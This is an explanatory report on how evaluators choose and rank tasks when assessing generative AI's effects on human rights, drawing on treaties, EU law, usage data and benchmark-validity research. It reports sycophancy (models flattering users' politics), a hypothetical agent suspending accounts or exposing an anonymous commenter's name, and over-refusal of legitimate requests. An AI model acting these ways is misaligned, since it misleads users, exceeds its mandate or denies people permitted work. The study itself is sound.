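An output can have a bad effect without affecting a right. A dull headline may lose a newspaper some readers, but it takes away nothing that Article 19 of the ICCPR protects. To support a claim that someone is responsible for an effect on a right, an evaluator should name the relevant paragraph of the treaty and the people or organisations responsible. These might include the model's developer, the company that built the newsroom's writing tool, the newspaper and the state.

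Human rights treaties bind states, not private newspapers or their private suppliers, but the state still has a duty to protect people, and the newspaper has its own responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles. The Council of Europe notes that the effective exercise of freedom of expression can require states to take positive measures even in relations between private parties. It also quotes a 2020 recommendation by its Committee of Ministers that companies must carry out human rights due diligence on algorithmic systems, meaning that they should look for possible harms and deal with them. Such recommendations do not bind companies, however.

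The European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on a generative AI case by December 2025, so it is hard to predict how far the state's duty to protect would extend. An evaluator can avoid overclaiming by writing that a task "could reduce readers' access to information, which the newspaper has a responsibility to respect under the UN Guiding Principles".

### A cricket report and an election story

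Suppose a newsroom uses the same model to write headlines for a cricket report and a story about tomorrow's election. One headline says the losing team won. The other says polling stations close at ten, when they actually close at eight. In both cases, people gave the model the task and its false output reached readers.

Article 19(2) of the ICCPR covers cricket scores too, so in law the cricket error can also affect a right. But it is less serious than the voting error. A cricket fan can check the scorecard and loses very little, while a voter who arrives at nine o'clock loses her vote, which Article 25 also protects. An evaluator would drop the cricket task because a serious effect is implausible.

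A story's subject is only a rough guide to whether its headline could affect a right. A cricket headline that falsely accuses a named player of fixing matches could ruin his reputation, and one that blames a defeat on a player's religion could encourage discrimination, while many political headlines are harmless. Raman and colleagues note that failing to correct a false claim about tax policy may matter less than failing to correct one that targets a marginalised group during a major political event. So it is better to describe the task as "writing headlines about accusations against people or groups" than to sort stories by newspaper section.

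### A draft for an editor and a headline that software publishes

Two newsrooms could use the same model and prompt and get the same error in the election headline, but handle the headline differently. In one, the model sends it to an editor as a draft. In the other, software publishes it immediately and sends an alert to readers' phones. A benchmark would still give both newsrooms the same score.

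In the first newsroom, the claim that an error would reach readers is uncertain until the evaluator knows how often editors notice such errors. The evaluator could give editors headlines with some planted mistakes and count how many of the mistakes they approve. In the second newsroom, which is automated, the claim is almost certainly true, and a correction may come too late for voters who have already seen the alert. The Council of Europe makes a similar point about chatbots on social networks, whose outputs can go straight onto the platform, where all its users can see them. An evaluator with time to test only one of the two newsrooms should usually choose the automated one.

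Many newsrooms may fall somewhere between these. An editor might choose one of five suggested headlines, but this gives the editor less control than it appears to if all five are versions of the same idea, particularly on a busy evening when there is little time to write a sixth. Raman and colleagues examined a sample of headlines and found that each model's headlines for a given article used much the same words.

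### The Council of Europe's three layers

Raman and colleagues start at the output, which they describe as the point where a model's behaviour enters the world, and deliberately leave out the supply chain behind it. The Council of Europe's guidance note of December 2025 starts earlier, dividing the making of a generative AI system into three layers, each with its own risks to freedom of expression.

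At the *foundation layer*, developers train a base model on large amounts of data. English is overrepresented in that data, so people who speak less common languages may get poorer information. At the *tool layer*, developers turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. They train it to give answers people like, which can make it flatter users and agree with their politics, a tendency called *sycophancy*. They also add filters, which can block too much or too little. The *product layer* is what users see, such as a chatbot or a newsroom's headline tool. Companies may give it a memory of past conversations or a search function that retrieves documents for the model.

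The same bad output can come from any layer of the system. If a chatbot gives a Welsh-speaking voter the wrong registration deadline, the training data may have contained too little Welsh, or the search function may have retrieved last year's page. If it refuses to answer, an overly strict filter is a more likely cause. The cause makes no difference to the voter, but it matters for deciding who should fix the problem, because the developer of the base model cannot correct a product company's outdated documents.

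Evaluators who look at each layer can also find tasks that a map of a newsroom would not show. For the foundation layer, they might repeat a test in less common languages. For the tool layer, they might ask for satire, since the Council of Europe warns that automated moderation may fail to recognise parody. For the product layer, they might test long conversations with the memory switched on, because a model that gives balanced answers to a stranger may give different ones to a user whose politics it has recorded. The effects of different layers can build on each other, for instance when a tool trained to please people also has a record of what pleases a particular user.

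The approach has limits as a way to choose tasks. The Council of Europe warns that outsiders have trouble observing the product layer, especially when one company controls all three layers. Its note also covers only freedom of expression, which under the European Convention includes the freedom to hold opinions, and largely leaves out discrimination and privacy. An evaluator who relied on it alone might trace how the headlines about Haitian immigrants misinformed readers but overlook how they affected the immigrants themselves.

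### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe has a broader method, HUDERIA, for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the method in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. An assessor begins with the context in which people will use the system, consults those it may affect, assesses the possible impacts and plans how to reduce them.

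Like the Berkeley procedure, HUDERIA starts from a particular use. But it covers the whole life of a system and produces an assessment with a plan, while the Berkeley procedure produces a task that researchers can turn into a benchmark. HUDERIA is also general, so someone who uses it to assess a headline tool will still have to work out how a headline could affect its readers. In December 2025, the Council of Europe called HUDERIA a "solid basis" for developing an approach specific to generative AI and freedom of expression, and advised states to require that human rights assessments of generative AI cover expression.

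### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates AI systems according to their risks. Article 27 requires some *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. This duty does not apply to the companies that develop the system.

The article, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain other deployers. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives banks and insurers as examples of the last group, and links public services to areas such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. The assessment's six parts fit the five claims quite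 well.

| What the deployer must describe | Claims it helps to check |
|---|---|
| The processes in which it will use the system | Use |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Use |
| The people and groups the system is likely to affect | Reach |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Property, effect |
| How humans will oversee the system | Reach |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain | Responsibility |

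A public university that wants a model to mark essays would probably have to do an Article 27 assessment, because the Act treats systems that evaluate learning as high-risk. The model could affect freedom of expression by giving lower marks to unpopular arguments, which students would then learn to avoid. The university would have to identify that risk and explain how lecturers will check the marks. But Article 27 requires only descriptions, so the university would not have to run a set of essays through the model and compare the results. It would be wise to do so anyway, because its account of the risk may otherwise be little more than a guess.

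A private newspaper's headline tool would almost certainly fall outside Article 27. Journalism is not on the Act's list of high-risk areas. The list does include systems intended to influence elections or voting, but a tool for summarising articles does not have that purpose. So the task that Raman and colleagues chose as a serious risk to two rights would not trigger the EU's rights assessment. The list and the researchers' choice may both be reasonable, because a legislator needs categories that companies can recognise in advance, while researchers can study any way an output might affect a right. Evaluators therefore should not use the high-risk list as their list of tasks.

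The duty is not yet in force. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems that Article 27 covers, because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems. The amending regulation also lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. This may save little work in assessing effects on these rights, since a misleading output can harm people without using any of their personal data.

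Deployers will have to complete a standard questionnaire and send it to the authority that supervises AI systems in their market. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, invites comments on a draft of the questionnaire until 15 January 2027, so it may still change. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out the process for public authorities in five phases. Writing for researchers with EU funding, Mantelero (2026) connects the assessment to the UN Guiding Principles in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, although his advice is not official EU guidance.

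### When an AI agent acts as well as writes

An *AI agent* is a system that can plan several steps and use software tools to carry them out. A newsroom might tell an agent to keep its comments section civil. The agent could then delete posts, suspend accounts, write to the people it suspended and change the rules for new comments, all without further instructions.

The use claim is more complicated here because the newsroom has given the agent a goal and the agent picks its own tasks. An evaluator who asked the newsroom for a list of tasks might hear only about deleting abusive posts. Starting from the agent's permissions would be safer, because an agent that can suspend accounts may do so even if nobody planned for it.

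In *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?*, Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026), who work at Google, argue that agents should take account of society at large and not only their users, partly because agents may affect people who have never used them. In their experiment, two small language models judged each of 100 simulated agent failures twice, once against a list of risks compiled from government and company policies, and once against a list based on the UDHR and human rights principles.

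In one scenario, an agent searches for earlier inventions that resemble a new surgical suture. It misses a Japanese manual and wrongly concludes that the inventor can patent the design. Under the first list, the judge treated this as a problem of advice in a heavily regulated industry and recommended disclaimers and a patent attorney. Under the second, the judge pointed out that a restrictive patent could keep patients from affordable treatment and suggested licensing the design in ways that protect access in poorer places.

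The patients appear only in the second analysis, which suggests that the choice of list affects whose interests an evaluator considers. But this was a small proof of concept, and the researchers compared the judges' feedback without training an agent on it. The scenario would also affect patients only if a patent office missed the same manual, the owner charged high prices, and patients had no good alternative. Anyone who used it to select a task would need evidence for each step.

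The argument that human reviewers will catch harmful outputs is also weaker for agents. An editor can read a draft before publication, but an agent may have sent a message to ten thousand subscribers before anyone looks at its log. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues had their judges consider whether a harm was hard to reverse and whether it fell on vulnerable people. An evaluator can ask the same two questions about each action an agent is permitted to take. A newsroom can usually restore a deleted comment if it keeps a copy, but it usually can't undo the disclosure of an anonymous commenter's name, so that disclosure is worth testing for even if it seems unlikely.

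Agents can also filter what people read. If a voter has an agent read the news each morning and summarize it in three sentences, the agent largely determines what news she receives. The Council of Europe warns that extensive use of agents in this way could weaken critical thinking. The evaluator would have to compare the summary with everything the agent read, because an accurate summary could still omit a story that would have changed her vote.

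## Finding common tasks and ranking them by risk

A map of one newsroom shows what its staff do with a model. To get results that matter to a whole profession, or to readers in several countries, an evaluator also has to find out how common each task is elsewhere. Interviews, surveys, chat logs and records of past failures all help, but each leaves out some of the people whose rights are at stake.

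### Interviews in 24 countries

Interviews can reveal uses that software companies would not have thought of. In *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) draw on interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about language models in law, education and journalism. They found that practitioners in the Global South tended to give models more ambitious work, while those in the Global North were typically more cautious, with some exceptions in both. They link this difference to need, as models have begun to stand in for lawyers, teachers and journalists where institutions are already overstretched. Interviewees in Asia, Africa, South America and the Middle East were generally positive about the effects, although they described uneven access to devices, training and internet connections.

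In Singapore, people who bring a case to a small claims tribunal have no lawyer, and a chatbot gives them legal information. They save legal fees, but they may lose a good claim if the chatbot is wrong or omits something a lawyer would have mentioned. Legal professionals in Singapore and Qatar use models to translate interviews and documents. South African journalists have models write formulaic stories, such as match reports and rewritten press releases, and Indian journalists do the same with stories on weather and share prices. An AI tutor used by thousands of students in the United Arab Emirates translates lessons between English and Arabic and turns material into audio for students with disabilities.

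An evaluator could take candidate tasks from these accounts. The tribunal chatbot is an obvious one for access to information, because the claimant has no lawyer to correct it. A case from Mexico is harder to classify. A teacher there had students put maths and physics questions to ChatGPT and then judge whether the answers were right. Popken and Raman see this as strengthening the critical thinking that freedom of thought depends on, but they warn that students without guidance may rely on the model instead of thinking. Some Mexican teachers told them they had received no guidance themselves. The evaluator therefore needs a more specific task description than "answering physics questions", one that includes what the students do with the answers.

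The argument that need drives ambitious use is only partly convincing. Several of the best examples come from Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, rich countries where such use may owe more to money or government policy than to a shortage of lawyers. The 56 interviews in 24 countries average fewer than three per country, which is enough to show that a use exists but not how common it is. Popken and Raman began the project in early 2023, so some accounts may concern models that people no longer use.

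Usage data give some support for the regional difference. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which analyses how people use its Claude models, cites an earlier finding that people in lower-income economies tend to use Claude in more automated ways, handing over a task with little further input. The difference remained after Anthropic adjusted for the mix of tasks. People who hand over a whole task are less likely to notice a mistake in it, so an evaluator should not assume that the human checks found in one country exist in another.

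Interview studies can also be very large. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. This gave the study broad coverage, but only of people who already used Claude. People who read a machine-written headline, or whose comments are removed by a moderation model, may never have used a chatbot. BSR advises assessors to consult the people whose rights a product could affect, including those who do not use it, and to consult independent experts or civil society groups when they can't reach those people directly.

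Popken and Raman also asked companies that work on language models about their own assessments. Most assessment of human rights risks happens when a company builds a model into a product for users, if it happens at all. No company told them that it had evaluated harms in numerous countries at once. Representatives of every company they interviewed described engineering work to evaluate models against the values in its own AI policy, but only some of those policies explicitly mentioned human rights. The article doesn't name or count the companies, so it is hard to know how widely these findings apply across the industry. But a company that studies a product in one country will tend to test the tasks people do there, and an American company would probably not think to test the tribunal chatbot.

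### Surveys of a profession

A survey can show how common a task is, at least within one profession. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, asked UK journalists how often they use AI and for which tasks. It found that 56% use AI professionally at least once a week and 16% have never used it for journalism.

| Task | UK journalists who use AI for it at least monthly |
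|---|---|
| Transcription and captioning | 49% |
| Translation | 33% |
| Grammar checking and copy-editing | 30% |
| Story research | 22% |
| Generating ideas | 16% |
| Writing parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% |
| Fact-checking and assessing sources | 12% |
| Writing first drafts of articles | 10% |

On these figures, translation is about twice as common as headline writing, the task that Raman and colleagues chose. Headline writing may still be a reasonable choice, because the table counts journalists, and one person on the homepage desk may write the headlines for fifty reporters. The table also leaves out whatever the publisher's software does without a journalist. Even in transcription, which seems the most routine task on the list, a model can misinform every reader of a quotation by dropping the word "not" from a minister's answer.

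More than 1,000 journalists answered the survey between August and November 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *Most UK journalists perceive AI threat, new RISJ research reveals*. The shares are probably higher now, two years later. The survey was still an improvement on earlier ones. Thurman points out in *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* that some of the larger earlier surveys mostly reached early adopters, and others mixed up what newsrooms were doing with what they planned to do. An evaluator who relied on a survey of plans could end up testing a task that nobody had taken up.

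### Chat logs

AI companies have the most direct evidence of which tasks are common, because they have users' conversations. They take a sample, have a model label each conversation by topic or output, and publish the totals. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic sorted Claude conversations into more than thirty types of output. The most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). OpenAI labels ChatGPT messages by topic in *From asking to doing* (2026), which covers use by more than a billion people. The most common topics are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. The fastest-growing is multimedia, which means making, analysing or finding images and other media. It accounts for 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, so a text-only benchmark would miss a larger share of use in those two countries than worldwide.

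These shares can change quickly. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research on ChatGPT, reports that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use while writing fell from 36% to 24%. An evaluator still using a task list from the start of that period would give too much weight to writing.

Evaluators can also use logs to see how closely people supervise a model, which they can learn from few other sources. When people wrote a blog post or article with Claude's chat and desktop assistants, the median conversation had 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work more independently, the median session that produced a post or article had only one human prompt. A survey would count both groups as "writing articles", but the Claude Code users had much less opportunity to correct the text before it was finished.

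The labels are a poor fit for human rights work, though, because an "explanation" may concern a pasta sauce or the rules for postal voting, and only a mistake about the second could stop someone from voting. Use is also spread across many tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier, so testing all ten would miss about four-fifths of that use.

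How common a task appears also depends on when the logs were collected. Around the US tax filing deadline in April 2026, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Questions about where and how to vote may well peak in the same way before an election, and a sample from another time of year would then make them look too rare to test. An evaluator interested in elections should ask for logs from the week before one.

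OpenAI's usage data leaves out some people altogether. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only the accounts that individuals usually manage, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business use. Headlines that a newspaper generates through a business account, for example, will not appear. *Data download*, which explains the method behind a version of the data that ran to December 2025, reports that the data also excludes users who opted out of sharing their messages for training, users who gave an age under 18, and deleted conversations. These exclusions matter because schoolchildren are very important to any study of freedom of thought, and a person who asks about a banned political party and then deletes the chat is the sort of user whose access to information an evaluator should worry about.

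A company can combine its logs with a survey to find out who its users are, but as with any survey, the people who answer may not represent all users. Of the roughly 9,700 Claude users whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage, only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

Companies also decide what to count. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that published analyses often answer the lab's questions rather than those of outside researchers, and that the public datasets available to researchers lean towards casual conversation. In a pilot, three outside research groups designed studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the results. This arrangement is promising for human rights evaluators, who could ask how many conversations concern voting, asylum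 or criticism of a government, questions outside the purpose of an economic index.

Even a perfect count would measure how common tasks are, not how important they are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes an analysis of 207,049 research sessions in which data analysis was the main use, at 33.7% of Claude sessions. But the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. Similarly, the most common task in a newsroom may be correcting grammar, even if other tasks matter more for freedom of expression.

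### Incident records

Incident records, such as press reports, complaints, court judgments and corrections columns, start from harm instead. The press report on asylum claims that failed because of bad machine translation, for example, points to a task that would hardly register in ChatGPT's totals. Evaluators can also ask the public for incidents. Raman and colleagues cite Mozilla's RegretsReporter, an investigation of YouTube's recommendation algorithm, as a project that used people's experiences to find patterns of harm that researchers alone would not see.

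A reported incident shows that an output can lead to harm, which a survey or log can't show, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Ten reported mistranslations could come from a hundred translations or from ten million. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a task is safe, because people mostly report harms that they notice and feel confident enough to complain about. A refugee whose claim failed because of a mistranslation can't report it if she doesn't know the cause, and almost nobody reports that a summary left out a story.

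The sources are most useful together. For example, an evaluator studying AI translation in newsrooms might learn from the survey that a third of UK journalists use it, from the asylum cases that translation errors can do serious damage, and from interviews which languages nobody in the newsroom can check.

### Severity and vulnerable groups

After listing the tasks, the evaluator has to rank them. Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles, companies that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to remedy if left until later. BSR follows this principle in its assessment of the generative AI value chain, which covers the businesses from data suppliers to the companies whose products people use. BSR judges severity by scale, scope and remediability, then pays particular attention to vulnerable groups.

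BSR looks for four kinds of vulnerability: laws or policies that favour one group over another, social customs that marginalise some people, life circumstances such as poverty, and a need to stay hidden. Suppose a newspaper uses a model to translate local news for a linguistic minority. The state may not recognise their language, their neighbours may look down on them, and many may be unable to pay for another news source. Some may have no residence permit and would never write to the editor about a mistake. Readers of the English edition would have more ways to discover the same mistake and would risk less by complaining.

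Vulnerability depends on the situation, so a fixed list of groups is not enough. BSR includes journalists among those who may be vulnerable. An editor is fairly powerful in her own newsroom, but she could be at much greater risk if the police used a model to summarise her articles.

These distinctions are useful partly because scope often doesn't help to separate one harm from another. BSR rated the scope of almost every harm in its assessment as very large, as might be expected for an industry whose products may affect billions of people.

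One solution is to count the people a task reaches in one organisation over a fixed period. Of two headline tools that both count as "very large" for the industry, one may have a thousand readers and the other a million. This works well for a newspaper but less well for a developer whose model serves thousands of newspapers, because the totals become huge again. Even then, the difference between ten million people and a billion is worth recording. Evaluators can also measure the share of a group that a task reaches. Three thousand readers are a very small share of a large country's population but may be nearly everyone who reads a small minority language.

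Raman and colleagues give special priority to tasks that affect large populations, such as marking standardised exams, and to tasks that affect particularly vulnerable groups, such as assessing how much help disabled people need from personal assistants. The second example would rank far below the first if only the number of people affected counted.

### Benefits and the order of testing

The Singapore chatbot helps people who could not afford a lawyer, but its priority for testing should depend on what happens to the claimants it misleads, however many others it helps. BSR says the UN's rule against offsetting also means that a company should not use a system's potential benefits to justify refusing to address its risks. This rules out subtracting the chatbot's benefits from the harm of its mistakes, which might otherwise move it far down the list.

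Under this rule, a company may have to deal with a risk from a useful product, but it can do so without withdrawing the product. If the newspaper responded to translation errors by closing the minority edition, it would take information away from the people it meant to protect. When two rights conflict, BSR looks for the fullest possible expression of both, a method it calls *counterbalancing*. Its conditions for restricting a right resemble those in Article 19(3), with an added ban on discrimination. Here, the newspaper could label machine translations and have a speaker of the language check stories about voting, courts and benefits.

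How easily a problem can be fixed also shouldn't affect a task's rank. BSR considers a company's *leverage*, its ability to change what others do, only when deciding how to respond. A newsroom that first tested whatever was easiest to fix could end up checking for spelling errors before more serious problems.

### Three newsroom tasks

The following figures are invented. In one month, a news organisation uses a model to write 2,000 headlines, each with 20,000 readers. The model also translates 400 articles for a linguistic minority, each with 3,000 readers, and answers 300,000 questions from individual readers.

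An *exposure* is one person reading one output. Headlines produce 40 million exposures (2,000 × 20,000), translations 1.2 million and answers 300,000. An evaluator who ranked tasks by exposures would test headlines first.

Now suppose that 0.1% of the headlines are harmful, in the sense that they mislead readers on something that matters, and that editors catch 80% of those. For translations the harmful share is 10%, and nobody checks them. For answers it is 1%, also unchecked. The number of harmful exposures is

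*N* × *r* × *p* × (1 − *c*),

where *N* is the number of outputs, *r* is the number of readers of each, and *p* and *c* are the two percentages just given.

| Task | Exposures | Harmful share (*p*) | Stopped by editors (*c*) | Harmful exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 40,000,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 8,000 |
| Translations | 1,200,000 | 10% | 0% | 120,000 |
| Answers | 300,000 | 1% | 0% | 3,000 |

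Translations now rank first, with fifteen times as many harmful exposures as headlines. Most of the reversal comes from the failure rates, which differ by a factor of a hundred. The editors account for less of it, since headlines would produce only 40,000 harmful exposures even if the editors caught nothing.

But the evaluator doesn't know the failure rates. Raman and colleagues use "likelihood" in two senses, at different stages. When choosing tasks, they ask how common a task is, which they can estimate from surveys and logs. After measuring the outputs, they combine this with how often the model fails, and they note that a rare failure in a very frequent task can still be a substantial risk. A frequent failure in a rare task can be one too, as the translations show, but an evaluator who knows only how common the task is will not see it.

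The evaluator can at least work out what would change the ranking. With the same editors, translations produce more harmful exposures than headlines if the failure rate for translations is more than about 6.7 times as high. That is easy to believe for a language in which models have had little training, but it may not be for a widely used one. Answers would rank above translations only if 40% of the answers were harmful, which is unlikely enough to set aside.

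Counting exposures also has weaknesses, because scope concerns the number of people, and 40 million exposures could come from 40 million people or from the same 20,000 people reading every headline. The difference also affects which right to examine, since the second case would be better for studying opinion.

The sum also treats every harmful exposure as equally bad. If the 3,000 harmful answers gave the wrong deadline for registering to vote, they could do more damage than 120,000 readings of a translation that misstates a council budget. An evaluator should first separate out any task with a credible risk of severe or irreversible harm, and use the number of harmful exposures to rank tasks whose harms are similar. The evaluator might then test answers about voting first, even though they have the lowest total.

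### Pilot tests

Evaluators can get rough failure rates from a *pilot*, a small test of several tasks before they commit to one. They don't need finished metrics for this, because people who know the field can read a sample of outputs and mark those that would mislead someone on an important point. Raman and colleagues did something similar after choosing their task. Two of them labelled 120 generated headlines by hand, along with the 14 that news organisations had published, and the team used the labels to design its metrics. The same few days of reading, spread over three tasks, could have helped them choose the task.

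A pilot of 100 translations would probably be enough in the example. If ten were harmful, the true rate would most likely be between about 5% and 18%, or 60,000 to 216,000 harmful exposures a month. That range is wide, but translations would remain a serious candidate anywhere in it.

Headlines are harder to test because failures are so rare. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 100 would contain no harmful headline nine times out of ten. If a test of *n* outputs finds no failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After 100 clean headlines, that limit is 3%. With the same editors, a 3% rate would give 240,000 harmful exposures, twice the estimate for translations, so the evaluator could not tell which task was worse. About 600 clean headlines would lower the limit to 0.5%, or 40,000 exposures, safely below the bottom of the range for translations.

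An evaluator who has some idea where the failures are can read fewer headlines. Suppose 5% of the headlines concern accusations against people or groups, and nearly all the harmful ones are among them. A 2% rate of harmful headlines in that group is then about 0.1% overall. Reading 100 accusation headlines should turn up about two harmful ones. The upper limit for such a result is around 7%, which implies only 0.35% of all headlines and 28,000 harmful exposures. This method assumes that the other headlines are mostly harmless, so it is wise to read a few dozen of those as well. The evaluator also needs to multiply the failure rate among accusation headlines by 5%, because applying it to every headline would exaggerate the risk twentyfold.

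The rule of 3/*n* also assumes that the outputs are independent. A model's headlines for the same article tend to be alike, so an evaluator would learn much less from 600 headlines for ten articles than from one headline for each of 600 articles. Small pilots should use as many separate articles as possible and leave variations in the prompt for the full test.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the readers who make them. For the translations, the evaluator needs someone fluent in both languages, preferably a member of the community, who would recognise insults that dictionaries don't list. If the newsroom can't find such a person for a two-day pilot, it almost certainly has nobody checking its translations every day.

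After a pilot, the evaluator may also change the description of a task. If eight of the ten harmful translations came from court reports, the full benchmark would be better focused on court reports than spread over recipes, football and the weather.

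## Why the task is chosen before the metric

After a pilot, an evaluator knows which task to test but may not have decided how to score it. Many evaluations instead start with an existing metric. For example, software that rates *toxicity*, roughly how rude or hateful a text is, can score every headline, translation and chatbot answer a newsroom produces. But nobody can tell what those scores mean for a human right without knowing what people do with the output.

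### The argument

The case for choosing the task first has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A metric is valid only as a measure of a stated concept.
2. A risk to a right is a concept about people in a particular use of a model.
3. So the evaluator has to fix the use before anyone can judge the metric.

The first premise comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they could not observe directly, such as personality. A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its designers intend it to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. For example, they consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid for school maths. Citing a GSM8K score as evidence of "logical reasoning" is a broader claim that needs more evidence. Reynolds (2026), drawing on educational measurement,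 likewise argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a benchmark cannot be valid in general, because validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of its scores.

The second premise follows from the UN's definition of an adverse impact, which concerns a person's ability to enjoy a right. The wrong closing time for polling stations could cause a reader of election news to miss her chance to vote, but the same error would be harmless in a novel.

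Raman and colleagues' comparison of tax policy with a marginalised group also applies to metrics. If a model leaves 20% of false claims uncorrected in stories about tax and 20% in stories about an ethnic minority, the metric gives the same result for both. The second result may be much more serious, because readers who believe the claims may turn against the people described. But a false claim about tax just before a referendum could also do a lot of damage, so the evaluator has to consider the possible harm as well as the percentage in both cases.

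An evaluator may think of a metric before she has a task, or reuse an old one, because the argument concerns what she can justify. She can't treat its scores as evidence about a right until she has shown that the metric works for the new task.

### From a right to a measuring instrument

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from political science that divides measurement into four levels. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that connects the term to observable things. *Measurement instruments* are the procedures for observing them, such as scoring rules and instructions for annotators, and *measurements* are the results.

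The main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator chooses the groups and a definition, then looks for observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. She then decides whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers should count the patterns, and writes instructions for them.

The same right can need different definitions for different tasks. In this illustration the percentages are invented.

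| Level | Answering voters' questions | Summarising a public inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Access to information | Access to information |
| Systematized concept | Answers that would make a voter miss a deadline or go to the wrong place | Summaries that omit a finding against a public body |
| Instrument | An election official checks answers against the rules | Two lawyers list the findings and check each summary for them |
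| Measurement | 1% of answers fail | 15% of summaries fail |

The two tasks differ at the second level, before anyone has built an instrument. The official's checklist would be useless for the inquiry, because a summary can get every date right and still omit the most damaging finding.

Wallach and colleagues argue that writing the definition down separately lets more people challenge it. A member of a minority may have strong views on which insults count, but little to say about a classifier's code. If researchers skip this step, they still make the same choices, but where outsiders can't easily find them. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotype benchmarks, defined stereotypes only broadly, so their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counted. Annotators told to mark "threats to freedom of thought" would probably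 disagree even more, since lawyers have not settled what the phrase covers.

The evaluator also has to define the *population*, the full set of outputs that her results should describe. Wallach and colleagues distinguish typical use from adversarial use, in which people try to provoke bad outputs. Typical use is better for learning what ordinary readers will encounter, while adversarial use suits a team building defences. If nobody has used a chatbot yet, an evaluator can't just reuse the questions people asked another chatbot, because later questions depend on earlier answers. She can simulate users, but then has to check that they behave like real ones.

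### The validity of existing benchmarks

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took their test items only from datasets that were easy to get. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

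*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites this review and concludes that the lack of evidence for validity makes many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. That seems too strong, because a benchmark can measure something useful even if its paper gives no evidence that it does. The review also covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, an evaluator who picks an established benchmark can't assume that its designers checked whether it measures what its name suggests, let alone whether it measures a risk to a right.

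### Applying one score to every task

According to *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), toxicity-scoring tools tend to flag harmless mentions of identity groups and to miss coded insults. A headline that repeats a false accusation against immigrants in polite language could therefore get a good score, while an immigrant's account of the abuse she suffered gets a bad one. If a company used the scores to block outputs, it could let the accusation through and stop her from telling her story. Wallach and colleagues similarly warn that a company might use measurements of demeaning text to suppress answers to members of a group who want help writing about their own lives.

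Refusal rates have a similar problem, because whether a refusal is a success depends on the task. A safety team might count refusals as successes, but refusing to write a satirical poem about a president is a failure. Refusal rates can mislead even for requests about biological research, where they seem most natural. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on such requests, some of which a safe model should refuse. It compared refusal rates with Youden's J, which is roughly the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of legitimate requests it refuses. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but had a J close to zero, so it barely distinguished dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J.

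*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures unnecessary refusals and harmful answers separately for this reason. It also corrects for the mix of prompts. If a test takes its prompts about one minority mostly from hostile forums, a model will refuse more of those prompts than prompts about other groups, even if it treats every group alike, and an evaluator could mistake this for discrimination.

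*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of a general score against particular tasks. It measured stereotypes about gender and occupation in seven models. Its "trick tests" included short puzzles, such as working out whether "he" in a sentence refers to the physician or the secretary. Its realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary software users and exercises for English learners. Both kinds of test used the same three formulas, so the main difference between them was the task.

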